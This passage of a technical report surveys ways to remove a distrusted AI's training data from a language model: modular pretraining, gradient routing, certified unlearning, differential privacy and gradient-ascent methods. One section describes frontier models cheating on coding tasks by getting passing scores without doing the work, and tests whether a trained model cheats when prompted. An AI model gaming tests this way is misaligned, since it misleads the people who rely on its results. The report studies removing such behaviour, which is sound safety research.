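A developer in Case C would care more about how the model performs before any deletion, because it collected the AI's text to improve the model and may never have reason to remove it. With the main test's settings, the complete model was poor at biology even with the reserved part switched on, and its compute penalty was 85%. The reserved part was small, and nothing else could learn from the biology articles. Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version, in which the reserved part was four times as wide and biology articles could change some shared weights too. The penalty before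 deletion fell to 30%, but the model forgot less after deletion, when the penalty was 88%.

### Modules that a developer can switch off

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, turned this trade-off into a setting. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, keeps a full-sized feed-forward network in each layer as the core and adds a much smaller module for each special dataset. There is no router. If $h$ is the input to a layer, $E_1$ the core network and $E_i$ the other modules, the output is

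$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h) + \sum_{i \ge 2} m_i\, E_i(h)$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. On a batch from special dataset $i$, both the core and module $i$ are on. The update always changes the module, and with probability $p_{\text{as}}$ it changes the core and the other shared weights too. On an ordinary batch, the update changes the core. With probability $p_{\text{cr}}$, the software also switches on a random module and trains it, so that the core works about equally well with modules on or off.

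Roland and colleagues varied $p_{\text{as}}$ in a model trained on synthetic children's stories, with four story topics as the special datasets. They measured results as a compute ratio, which is the fraction of the ordinary model's training compute that would give the same loss. A ratio of 0.9 therefore corresponds to a 10% penalty.

| | $p_{\text{as}} = 0$ | $p_{\text{as}} = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
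| Special topic, module on | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Special topic, module off | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Special topic, module off, after brief fine-tuning on it | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Models trained with a special topic filtered out scored 0.78 on it, and 0.87 after the same fine-tuning. GRAM nearly matched them at $p_{\text{as}} = 0.3$, with 0.77 and 0.86. But it removed more than filtering did at one end of the $p_{\text{as}}$ range and less at the other, so the match depends partly on a well-chosen setting. Matching scores show that two models predict certain text equally well, which is much weaker than showing that they are the same kind of model.

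The more realistic tests used papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language. With $p_{\text{as}} = 0.5$, a GRAM model with 800 million parameters roughly matched models trained on separately filtered data, both on the core data and on the fields it kept and lost. GRAM needed one training run, while filtering needed five. GRAM stayed close to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both methods removed more of the unwanted fields as the models grew. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and at 5 billion parameters GRAM scored higher than the trend on the fields it kept, which the researchers attribute to a change in how they accumulated gradients.

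When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data, GRAM did much better than filtering. On the deleted fields, GRAM's ratio was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for a filter that could use only the remaining labels. On the core data, GRAM's ratio was 0.96 and the filter's was 0.99.

### Why these deletions are approximate

Deleting a module removes what its own weights learned, but not what the core learned from the same data. In GRAM, with $p_{\text{as}} = 0.5$, about half the batches from the special datasets also trained the core directly. In SGTM, unlabelled text from the forget set can also train the core.

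There is also an indirect effect, which masking the gradients doesn't prevent. Suppose the core contributes $g(x)$ to a prediction, a removable part contributes $h(x)$, and the correct answer is $y$. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - g(x) - h(x))^2$, the gradient for the core's weights is

$$-\,\big(y - g(x) - h(x)\big)\,\nabla g(x)$$

The $h(x)$ term in this expression comes from the removable part. Whenever that part is on, the core therefore learns only what the part doesn't already supply, even from retain-set examples. Deleting the part then removes information that the core didn't learn from those examples.

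*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) proves that a simple network, after its removable part is deleted, differs from one that never saw the data, and that the difference grows with training. The paper reports the same pattern in a small language model in which repeated stories could update only reserved neurons. Even with those neurons in place, the model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model did, because the rest of the model had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Removing the neurons made its predictions worse still, by an amount that grew with training.

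Their alternative lets the core learn from every document and also gives each document its own small selection of extra neurons. Wording that the model sees repeatedly collects in those neurons, while patterns common to many documents settle in the core. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the extra neurons closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. With a distrusted AI's data, though, this method would probably isolate the AI's exact sentences, which matter little, and leave its habits in the core, because they recur across a tenth of the training set.

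A developer with complete labels could block both effects. In GRAM, it would set $p_{\text{as}}$ and $p_{\text{cr}}$ to zero. In SGTM, it would label every document, so the reserved part is off for all retained text. Training on the distrusted AI's text must also leave the embeddings, the normalisation weights and the optimizer's running averages for the core unchanged. The core would then learn only from the retain set, and the deletion would be exact in the same sense as a masked retraining run. But the complete model would perform worse. When Roland and colleagues set $p_{\text{cr}}$ to zero in the story test, the core's ratio was 0.98 with the modules off and 0.87 with one on.

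A simpler exact design is to train the core on the retain set alone, freeze it and then train a LoRA adapter on each special dataset. Roland and colleagues tested this as a comparison, and with full labels it matched both GRAM and filtering while using the same total compute as ordinary training. They also found that the training method mattered more than whether the removable part was an adapter or a small network. For a developer with good provenance records, gradient routing may therefore offer little that frozen adapters don't. Gradient routing did better in these tests when labels were missing, where the adapters did as badly as filtering, and when several modules were on at once, where the adapters interfered with each other. A developer that used text from a dozen AIs would normally be in the second situation, with all their modules on.

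### Isolating AI-written coding data

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of gradient routing so far, which used AI-written data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on records of frontier models attempting programming tasks. In half the records, the AI had cheated by getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. The researchers labelled a random fifth of the cheating records, or a tenth of all the data, and left the rest unlabelled.

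The GRAFT method adds two equal-sized adapters to a frozen model. Labelled records update only the "forget" adapter, at double strength. Most unlabelled records update both adapters, but a random 1% update only the "retain" adapter, so that it learns to work without the forget adapter. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did. It solved as many tasks honestly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The filtered model and the original Qwen model each cheated on about 30% of tasks under the same prompt. A model with both adapters trained on all the data cheated on about 80% after one adapter was deleted, so the improvement came from the routing. Without the prompt, most models cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, too few to tell the methods apart. Each method had only one training run.

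GRAFT thus handled unlabelled data well, but it did so by removing a behaviour, and it removed more than retraining would have. A model retrained without the cheating records would still cheat on about 30% of tasks when told to, because Qwen did that before this training. We also learn little from the test about separating text by author, since AIs wrote both the honest and the dishonest records. Most honest records updated both adapters, so deleting one may also have removed some useful skill, a risk that Ward and colleagues acknowledge.

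The researchers also applied GRAFT to reinforcement learning, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, by sending the updates from flagged attempts to the forget adapter. In principle, this could help isolate contributions that sharding by author misses. For example, a developer could flag every attempt that a particular AI had graded, though the isolation would be incomplete because the grades also shape later attempts.

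### A tenth of the tokens, on every subject

In Case C, the removable part would have to hold what the model learned from 2 trillion tokens. None of the published tests closely resembles this.

| Method | Largest model | Data to remove | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexOlmo | 37 billion parameters | News articles | About 4% |
| SGTM | 254 million | Biology articles | 3.7% |
| GRAM | 5 billion | Four technical fields | 1% in total |
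| GRAFT | 32 billion | Records of cheating | About half, a fifth of it labelled |

GRAM's story test came closer in quantity, with special topics making up 20% of the tokens. The core's ratio stayed at about 0.88 with 4 to 20 modules. But the modules still corresponded to topics.

Labelled text should be no harder to isolate when it covers every subject, because the label alone determines which weights change. The core is active while the module trains, so the module mainly has to learn what the core hasn't already learned from other authors, which is largely what the developer wants to be able to delete. Early in training, however, the core has learned little, so the module would also learn a good deal of ordinary language and knowledge.

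Missing labels are a bigger problem than the published results suggest. Suppose the records missed 1% of the AI's text, or 20 billion tokens. At the leakage Shilov and colleagues measured for Spanish, the core would learn as much from this text as from normal training on 100 to 400 million tokens. But Spanish has its own words, so the model can easily direct it to the weights that process Spanish. An unlabelled page about Python by the distrusted AI looks much like anyone else's, so it might well train the core in the normal way. Nobody has measured absorption for text that differs only in its author.

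The module could also absorb knowledge from the retained text, which would be lost when the module is deleted. In the Wikipedia test, SGTM's penalty was 5% on distant subjects such as history but 38% on subjects close to biology. If the distrusted AI wrote about everything, no subject would be distant. If the 38% penalty applied throughout, deleting the module would reduce a model that cost $61 million to train to the level of one that cost about $38 million. That is a pessimistic guess based on a very small model, and the developer could avoid most of the loss by labelling the retained text too, so that the module is off when the model reads it. The core would then lose only the benefit of a tenth of the data, as a retrained model would.

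The stricter the isolation, the more the module has to store by itself. Each module in GRAM's 800-million-parameter model had 49 million parameters for about 40 million tokens of text, though training repeated some of that text. A FlexOlmo expert had roughly 4 billion parameters for 50 billion tokens, or about 12 tokens per parameter. If the invented model's module had 20 billion parameters, it would add about a tenth to the computation needed to run the model and would have to learn from 100 tokens per parameter. That ratio is probably workable, since the whole invented model trains at it, but it is far outside what anyone has tried with a removable part.

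FlexOlmo has a further difficulty, because its router sends each token to experts that suit the token's subject. Text by an AI that wrote about everything would have an average summary close to that of the public data, and so would the text of a second or third such AI. The router would therefore have little basis for choosing between the experts trained on these texts. When Shi and colleagues initialized the router's vectors randomly, the vectors ended up nearly alike and the experts were harder to combine. The developer could run all the experts trained on AI text for every token, but this would require more computation.

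Letting the model organise its own experts doesn't help confine a distrusted AI's data. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) argue that fixed divisions of the data limit a model's performance, and they require only that all the tokens in a document draw on the same pool of experts. Groups of experts then formed by subject, without any labels. In a model with 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, keeping only the most relevant quarter of the experts for a subject lowered scores by about one percentage point, compared with ten for an ordinary mixture of experts. This is useful for running a smaller model on a single subject, but a distrusted AI's documents would be scattered across all the groups, as they would be with shards grouped by subject.

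Even a cleanly isolated module can influence the core after pretraining. If the module is on while the model generates answers in reinforcement learning, updates can train the module's habits into the core. Even hidden traits could transfer this way, because the core and the complete model share most of their weights. Roland and colleagues say they don't know how post-training would affect the separation. Morrison and colleagues' experience suggests that developers will have trouble keeping the core frozen at this stage.

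The safest course would be to save the core at the end of pretraining and, if the developer comes to distrust the AI, repeat post-training from that copy with the module off. Under the earlier assumptions, that would cost about $16 million, compared with roughly $70 million for retraining from scratch.

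## Certified unlearning by adding noise

A developer that trained one ordinary model on all its data has no shard or module to delete. With certified unlearning, it could change the finished model and prove that the result is close to a retrained one, within the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ bounds defined at the start. The proof would cover every trait the distrusted AI passed on, including those nobody has noticed, because it compares whole distributions of weights. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a guarantee also limits how much small changes to the weights can restore the removed material. As with retraining, an auditor would have to check the procedure as well as the weights.

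### How noise hides a difference

Think of the original weights and the retrained weights as two points at most $\Delta$ apart. If the developer adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every original weight, the possible results form a cloud around the first point. The same noise would turn the retrained model into an identical cloud around the second. When $\sigma$ is much larger than $\Delta$, the clouds overlap almost completely, and nobody can tell from one set of noisy weights which cloud it came from. A standard result, the Gaussian mechanism, gives a sufficient amount of noise for $\varepsilon$ up to 1:

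$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

*Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) applies this result to unlearning. The logarithm of the ratio between the two clouds' probabilities follows a normal distribution with mean $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\Delta/\sigma$. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the formula gives $\sigma = 4.84\,\Delta$, so the logarithm has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.21. It exceeds the permitted value of 1 only when it is almost five standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability below $\delta$.

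The noise needed on each weight doesn't depend on the number of weights, because only noise along the line between the two points hides the difference. The developer can't know the line's direction without retraining, so it has to add equal noise in every direction. In a model with $d$ weights, the noise then has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The method is therefore practical only if the developer can prove that $\Delta$ is very small, and more weights make this harder.

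### Certified removal from convex models

For some simple models, a developer can calculate roughly the weights that retraining would produce, because the loss of a convex model, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, has a single lowest point. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) used this to delete data from linear classifiers.

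At the lowest point $w^*$, the gradients of all $n$ training examples cancel out. If the developer deletes $m$ examples, the remaining gradients no longer cancel, and the lowest point moves. Let $g_S$ be the sum of the deleted examples' gradients, including their share of the penalty, and let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the remaining loss curves in every direction. One Newton step gives

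$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1} g_S$$

This is the lowest point of the parabola that best matches the remaining loss near $w^*$. In least-squares regression the loss is itself a parabola, so the step lands exactly on the retrained model and needs no noise. In logistic regression a small error remains, which can still reveal the deleted data. Guo and colleagues describe a regression in which one weight is non-zero only if a particular example was in the training set, so a small but non-zero weight after deletion would show that the example had been there.

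To hide the error, the method adds a random linear term to the loss before training, which tilts the loss by an unknown amount. It also keeps a running total of the possible error from successive deletions and retrains the model when that total exceeds what the random term can hide.

In one test, they trained a classifier on a million photographs, using features from a network already trained on other photographs. Preparing for deletions lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. The system could then delete over 10,000 photographs before it needed retraining. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining.

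A tenth of the data is a much larger request than this 1%. If the developer removes $m$ examples in a single step, the remaining slope of the loss, which measures the error, is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma G^2 m^2}{\lambda^2 (n-m)}$$

where $G$ limits the size of any example's gradient, $\gamma$ limits how quickly the curvature changes and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Because of the $m^2$, removing a tenth of a million examples at once raises this limit about 11 billion times compared with removing one. The limit is pessimistic, and bounds computed from the actual data were several orders of magnitude lower in the tests.

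### Why the bound fails for deep networks

Guo and colleagues didn't remove any data's influence from the network that supplied the features, and they state that their method doesn't support non-convex losses. A deep network's loss has many low points, and retraining might end at a different one from the original run. A Newton step uses only the curvature around the current weights, so it doesn't limit how far away the retrained model could be.

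Language model training also stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so the gradients don't cancel. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) point out in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* that certificates based on Newton steps include the error from unfinished training, which can make them meaningless. The computation is also infeasible, because the Hessian for 200 billion weights has $4 \times 10^{22}$ entries, and inverting it would take roughly $8 \times 10^{33}$ operations, over 300 million times as many as the original training run.

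Having many weights causes trouble even when the loss is convex. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) found that a single Newton step then needs so much noise that it damages the rest of the model, even when only one example goes. Two steps need far less. With $t$ steps, the required noise is on the order of

$$\left(\frac{m^3}{n}\right)^{2^{t-2}}$$

Extra steps shrink this only if $m$ is below the cube root of $n$. For a corpus of 20 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, the cube root is about 2,700, but the distrusted AI wrote two billion of those documents.

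Several later methods dropped the convexity requirement but still assumed a smooth loss. Most also required a measure of that smoothness, which developers can't easily compute for a modern network.

### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, make no assumptions about the loss. Instead of proving that the original and retrained models are close, they force them to be close. The procedure has three stages:

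1. Clip the weights. If the list of all the weights, treated as a vector, is longer than a chosen radius $C_0$, scale it down to that length. A retrained model clipped in the same way would be at most $2C_0$ away.
2. Train on the retain set for $T$ steps, clipping each gradient $g_t$ to a length of at most $C_1$ and adding fresh noise $\xi_t$ to every weight:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\big(\text{clip}_{C_1}(g_t) + \lambda\theta_t\big) + \xi_t$$

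3. Fine-tune on the retain set in the ordinary way. This stage needs no noise, because it doesn't use the forget set and so can't weaken the guarantee.

The term $\lambda\theta_t$ is weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step. Without it, the procedure achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning, for $\varepsilon$ below $3\ln(1/\delta)$, if the variance of the noise at each step is

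$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\, T}\,\big(C_0 + C_1\eta T\big)^2$$

The proof compares the real run with an imaginary one that starts from the clipped retrained model. The two begin at most $2C_0$ apart. At each step their clipped gradients might point in opposite directions, widening the gap by at most $2\eta C_1$. The noise must therefore hide a total gap of $2C_0 + 2\eta C_1 T$. Hiding a gap of length $a$ in one step uses privacy budget in proportion to $a^2/\sigma^2$. Dividing the gap equally among $T$ steps uses $1/T$ as much as hiding it all at once, which is why $T$ appears in the denominator.

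The noise the theorem requires depends on the two clipping radii, the step size, the number of steps, any weight decay and the chosen $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, but not on the size of the forget set. Deleting one document takes as much noise as deleting two trillion tokens, because the clipping already allows for a retrained model anywhere within the radius.

The guarantee also differs from the definition given earlier because it compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same clipping and noise. It can therefore hold even if both models perform badly.

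The tests used a random tenth of the data as the forget set, the same share as the distrusted AI's, and set $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The networks were tiny, with about 4,000 weights for recognising handwritten digits and 20,000 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The table shows how many passes through the data each method needed on CIFAR-10. "Noise added once" means clipping the weights, adding all the noise in one step and then fine-tuning.

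| Target accuracy | Retraining | Noise added once | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

The saving over retraining fell from 44% at the 40% target to 23% at the 50% target, and even 50% is a low score for this task. In a harder test with 100 categories, Koloskova and colleagues froze a network pretrained on public photographs and trained only a small three-layer network on top. Noisy fine-tuning reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes, while retraining took 34.

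In one CIFAR-10 run, accuracy fell almost to zero during the 30 noisy steps, then overtook retraining after about one pass of ordinary fine-tuning. The paper suggests that some of the original training survived. But weight decay halved the weights at every step, so after 30 steps the original weights' contribution was about a billionth of its former size and far smaller than the noise. The head start over retraining probably came from something else.

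### The noise in a model with 200 billion weights

Adding all the noise at once is the easiest version to calculate. Clipping to a radius $C$ makes the sensitivity $\Delta = 2C$, and the Gaussian mechanism then gives

$$\sigma = 2C\sqrt{2\ln(125{,}000)} \approx 9.7\,C$$

The paper's settings for this method agree, with a $\sigma$ of 9.69 for a radius of 1. Over 200 billion weights, the noise has a length of about $9.7\,C \times \sqrt{2 \times 10^{11}}$, or 4.3 million times $C$. The clipped weights have a length of at most $C$, so nothing useful would survive. A smaller radius doesn't help, because it shrinks the weights and the noise in the same proportion. If the 200 billion were only the weights used for each token, and the total were ten times larger, as in Nemotron 3 Ultra, the noise would be about three times longer.

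Noisy fine-tuning makes each dose of noise much smaller. At the best number of steps, $T = C_0/(\eta C_1)$, the theorem gives $\sigma \approx 20\,C_0/\sqrt{T}$. With 800,000 steps, as many as in the original training, that is only $0.023\,C_0$ per weight. But the doses add up. Without weight decay, independent noise over $T$ steps has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{T}$, and by the theorem

$$\sigma\sqrt{T} = \frac{3\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}\,\big(C_0 + C_1\eta T\big) \approx 10\,\big(C_0 + C_1\eta T\big)$$

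The term $C_1\eta T$ is the furthest that all the gradient steps together could move the weights. For a model with 200 billion weights, the accumulated noise is therefore more than 4 million times as long as the original weights and the largest possible correction combined, however many steps the developer takes. Weight decay shrinks the noise but also shrinks the original weights, so the ratio doesn't improve. The paper's more precise version of the theorem changes the constants but not the $\sqrt{d}$. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that large numbers of parameters limit their method.

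After this treatment, the model would be effectively random, so the developer would have to train it on the retain set, which would cost about as much as retraining ($55 million).

To keep the noise to 1% of the weights' length, the developer would have to prove that the original and retrained weights differ by less than five billionths of their length. Real training runs differ by far more than that. In Abdullah X's tests on Pythia 160M, the weights of two clean versions that differed only in how the batches were packed were about 3.2 apart. Hiding even that difference would take noise of about 16 on every weight, and trained weights are usually well below 1.

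### Preventing the collapse in accuracy

Noise can ruin the accuracy of models much smaller than a frontier model. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied noisy fine-tuning to a small image transformer on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

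They also argue that a guarantee as general as Koloskova's can't both preserve accuracy and save much time. The guarantee holds for any two starting models, so one of them could have random weights. Suppose noisy fine-tuning turns the original model into a good one in far fewer steps than retraining needs. The same number of steps from random weights must then succeed almost as often:

$$\Pr[\text{failure from random weights}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{failure from the original}] + 2\delta$$

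With $\varepsilon = 1$, failure from random weights would be at most about 2.7 times as likely. The developer would then have found a faster way to train from scratch, which contradicts the assumption that retraining needs more steps. The argument is weaker for large $\varepsilon$, and it depends on a slightly less reliable training run taking about as long as a more reliable one. It could also explain Koloskova's results. Someone who followed the same procedure from random weights should have done nearly as well, so the measured saving may come from a slow retraining baseline.

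Dolgova and Stich make two changes. The first divides the space of weights into blocks of independent directions and adds noise to one block at a time while the others stay fixed. The noise on each weight is no smaller, but each step disturbs less of the network. With ten blocks, the noise vector added at each step would be about a third as long, which makes little difference against a factor of 4 million.

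The second change replaces the clipping radius with an estimate of the distance between the original and retrained weights. The guarantee then no longer has to cover random starting weights, so the argument above doesn't apply. After unlearning one of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, the model scored 83.4% on the test images, compared with 86.1% for a retrained model, and unlearning took 51 seconds instead of 46 minutes.

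This is a large saving, but the certificate now depends on a distance that has no general proven limit for modern models, though limits exist for convex losses and some shallow networks. Dolgova and Stich measured the distance in ten pairs of training runs with the same random seeds, one run on the full data and the other with some of the data replaced. They treat the certificate as conditional on that distance and recommend measuring again when the kind of deletion changes. For the invented model, twenty such runs would cost about $1.2 billion, and the first run without the distrusted AI's data would already produce the clean model the developer wanted. Measuring the distance on small models would be cheaper, but the developer would need a proven rule for how the distance grows with model size.

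### Fitting the noise to the data

In 2026, Heinzler and colleagues reduced the noise while keeping the proof, though only for simpler models. They let the noise depend on the data that remain, because unlearning has to hide only what the developer removed, whereas differential privacy has to protect every record in every possible dataset. For instance, if most of the remaining values in a list lie close to the median, restoring a few deleted values can barely change the median, so little noise is needed.

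For a convex loss, they show that deleting $m$ examples moves the lowest point by at most

$$\frac{mL}{n\lambda_R}$$

where $n$ is now the number of retained examples, $L$ limits the size of the gradients and $\lambda_R$ is the smallest curvature of the retained data's loss. Earlier methods used the smallest curvature that any dataset could produce. For a Newton step, the saving in noise grows with the cube of the ratio between the two. In tests on handwritten digits with a weak penalty, the old noise left a classifier guessing almost at random, while the new noise let it approach the accuracy of retraining.

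The distance doesn't shrink in a larger dataset if the forget set grows in proportion. When the distrusted AI's share is a tenth of the training data, $m/n$ is one-ninth at any scale. The formula also needs positive curvature in every direction, which a deep network's loss doesn't generally have. Heinzler and colleagues leave methods for large models to future work, along with efficient ways to compute the noise.

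Benarroch and colleagues also fit the noise to the deleted example. At each training step, an example moves the weights by the step size times the length of its gradient. The sum of these movements over the run is an upper bound on how far the example could have shifted the final model. In tests with a simple model on top of a frozen image network, the noise required for the same guarantee varied about tenfold between examples.

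The method extends to groups. A developer that identifies a group before training needs to store only one extra number for it, so with provenance records it could easily keep a total for each AI contributor. But the proof assumes that no training step widens an existing gap between two runs. Smooth convex losses meet this condition if the steps are small enough, but deep networks generally don't. If each of the invented model's 800,000 updates widened the gap by a hundredth of a percent, an early difference could grow by a factor of more than $10^{34}$. When the original training was noisy, the certificate covers only ridge regression, a penalised form of least squares.

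### Differential privacy from the start

A developer could also limit the influence of every document during the original training. The usual method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient and adds noise to every update. If training is differentially private, the distribution of models it could produce would be almost the same without any one document, so deleting that document requires no further work. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that a model trained without differential privacy can't acquire the guarantee later, so the developer has to decide before training.

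The guarantee weakens as the number of deleted documents grows. To compare training with and without $k$ documents, imagine removing them one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so $k$ removals can change it by $e^{k\varepsilon}$. The small allowance $\delta$ grows too, and an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee for one document becomes

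$$\big(k\varepsilon,\; k e^{k\varepsilon}\delta\big)$$

for $k$ documents. Starting from $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the second term exceeds 1 at ten documents, and the guarantee is then empty. More careful accounting can postpone this, but only to a point. To keep $\varepsilon$ at 1 for all two billion of the distrusted AI's documents, the developer would need an $\varepsilon$ of $5 \times 10^{-10}$ for each one. Koloskova and colleagues calculate that the noise must grow at least in proportion to $k$.

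They also tried DP-SGD on the 100-category photographs, training a small network on top of the frozen one. They made the task much easier by deleting only 0.5% of the data and allowing $\varepsilon = 50$, which is too loose to give a useful guarantee. Accuracy still never exceeded 20% in 50 passes.

Guo and colleagues got better results by training a feature network with differential privacy and using certified removal only for the linear classifier on top. At an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.1, with ten deletions, the combined model read house numbers with 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a fully private network. The feature network's guarantee still weakens with every further deletion.

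In principle, the developer could treat everything the distrusted AI wrote as a single record and limit its combined influence. The model would then be almost the same whether or not it had trained on those two trillion tokens. This would solve the unlearning problem only because the model would have learned almost nothing from the AI's text, including whatever made it worth buying or generating.

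## Gradient ascent and related fine-tuning methods

Approximate methods give up the proof. The most common ones train the finished model a little further, with a loss that falls as the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. The simplest is gradient ascent, which is ordinary training with the sign reversed:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t; S_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is a batch from the forget set. Each step raises the loss on that batch, so its text becomes less likely.

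Gradient ascent is usually justified as undoing the steps by which the model learned the data, though it can't do so exactly because those steps used gradients computed at earlier weights, with other batches in between. A better argument applies to a model at the lowest point of its loss. At that point the gradients of all the training data sum to zero, so a tiny step that raises the loss on the forget set lowers it on the retain set. The Newton step used in certified removal starts from the same gradient but corrects it for the curvature of the loss, a correction that gradient ascent omits.

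### A loss with no floor

Take a model reduced to a single number $z$, which gives one word in the forget set the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss is $-\log p$, and a step of gradient ascent replaces $z$ with

$$z - \eta(1-p)$$

Suppose $p$ starts at 99%, a retrained model would have $p$ at 20%, and $\eta = 1$. The first step has little effect because $1-p$ is only 0.01, and the probability takes about 100 steps to fall to 50%. About two steps later it passes 20%, the value the developer wants, and keeps falling. As $p$ approaches zero, $1-p$ approaches 1, so each further step divides the probability by about 2.7. A hundred steps after $p$ reaches 50%, it is about $10^{-43}$ and the loss is still rising at its maximum rate. Ordinary training avoids this because its steps shrink as the prediction improves.

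The weights behind this prediction also produce all of the language model's others, so continually lowering its probability eventually ruins them too. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls this catastrophic collapse and reports it on *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because nothing else has been written about these authors and fine-tuning takes little compute, researchers can compare the result with a model fine-tuned without the deleted ones.

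TOFU has two main scores. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned and retrained models on the deleted authors. If it is above 0.05, the difference is not statistically significant. Model utility combines results on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 5% of the authors, utility soon fell to zero. Forget quality improved briefly and then fell as well, and the model's answers became gibberish. Stopping early helps, but they found no pattern that a developer could use to decide when to stop.

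### Repairs to gradient ascent

The first repair adds a term for the retain set. The developer minimises

$$-L(\theta; S) + \lambda L(\theta; D \setminus S)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. This method, known as gradient difference, bounds nothing. The first part can still fall without limit, and the second only pulls back on whatever retained text the developer samples. In tests on two models, *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) found that gradient difference still cost a good deal of utility.

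Zhang and colleagues changed the forget term itself. Their method, negative preference optimization (NPO), borrows from a way of training on preference pairs, but treats each forget-set text as a rejected answer with no preferred one beside it. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the current model's probability of text $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the original model's. The loss, averaged over the forget set, is

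$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the one that gradient ascent uses, multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

$W$ starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With $\beta = 1$, it is 0.18 once the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and 0.02 at a hundredth. In the one-number example, the probability would be about 0.5% a hundred steps after the halfway point, instead of $10^{-43}$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

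Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple logistic model, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Because the logarithm grows without bound, NPO delays the collapse but does not rule it out.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, found two faults in NPO. Since $W$ is 1 for every text at the start, NPO begins as plain gradient ascent and does much of its damage to utility early on. It also measures progress by how far a probability has fallen from its original value, so it goes on suppressing text that the model hardly knew in the first place. Their version, SimNPO, drops the original model and uses the average probability per token. With $|y|$ for the number of tokens, and leaving out an optional margin that they usually set to zero, the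 loss is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)$$

This loss lies between zero and $(2/\beta)\log 2$. The weight on each text's gradient is at most $1/|y|$ (the paper gives a looser limit of $2/|y|$), which keeps long documents from dominating the update. Developers normally combine NPO or SimNPO with a retain term.

The table shows what Fan and colleagues measured when they removed 5% of the TOFU authors from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

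| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Probability of correct answers about retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

SimNPO's forget quality is nearly perfect, and its overall utility looks close to the original model's. But the model lost almost half its confidence in the facts most similar to the deleted ones, which it was supposed to keep. The overall utility score partly obscures this loss because it also covers real authors and general facts, on which SimNPO did little harm.

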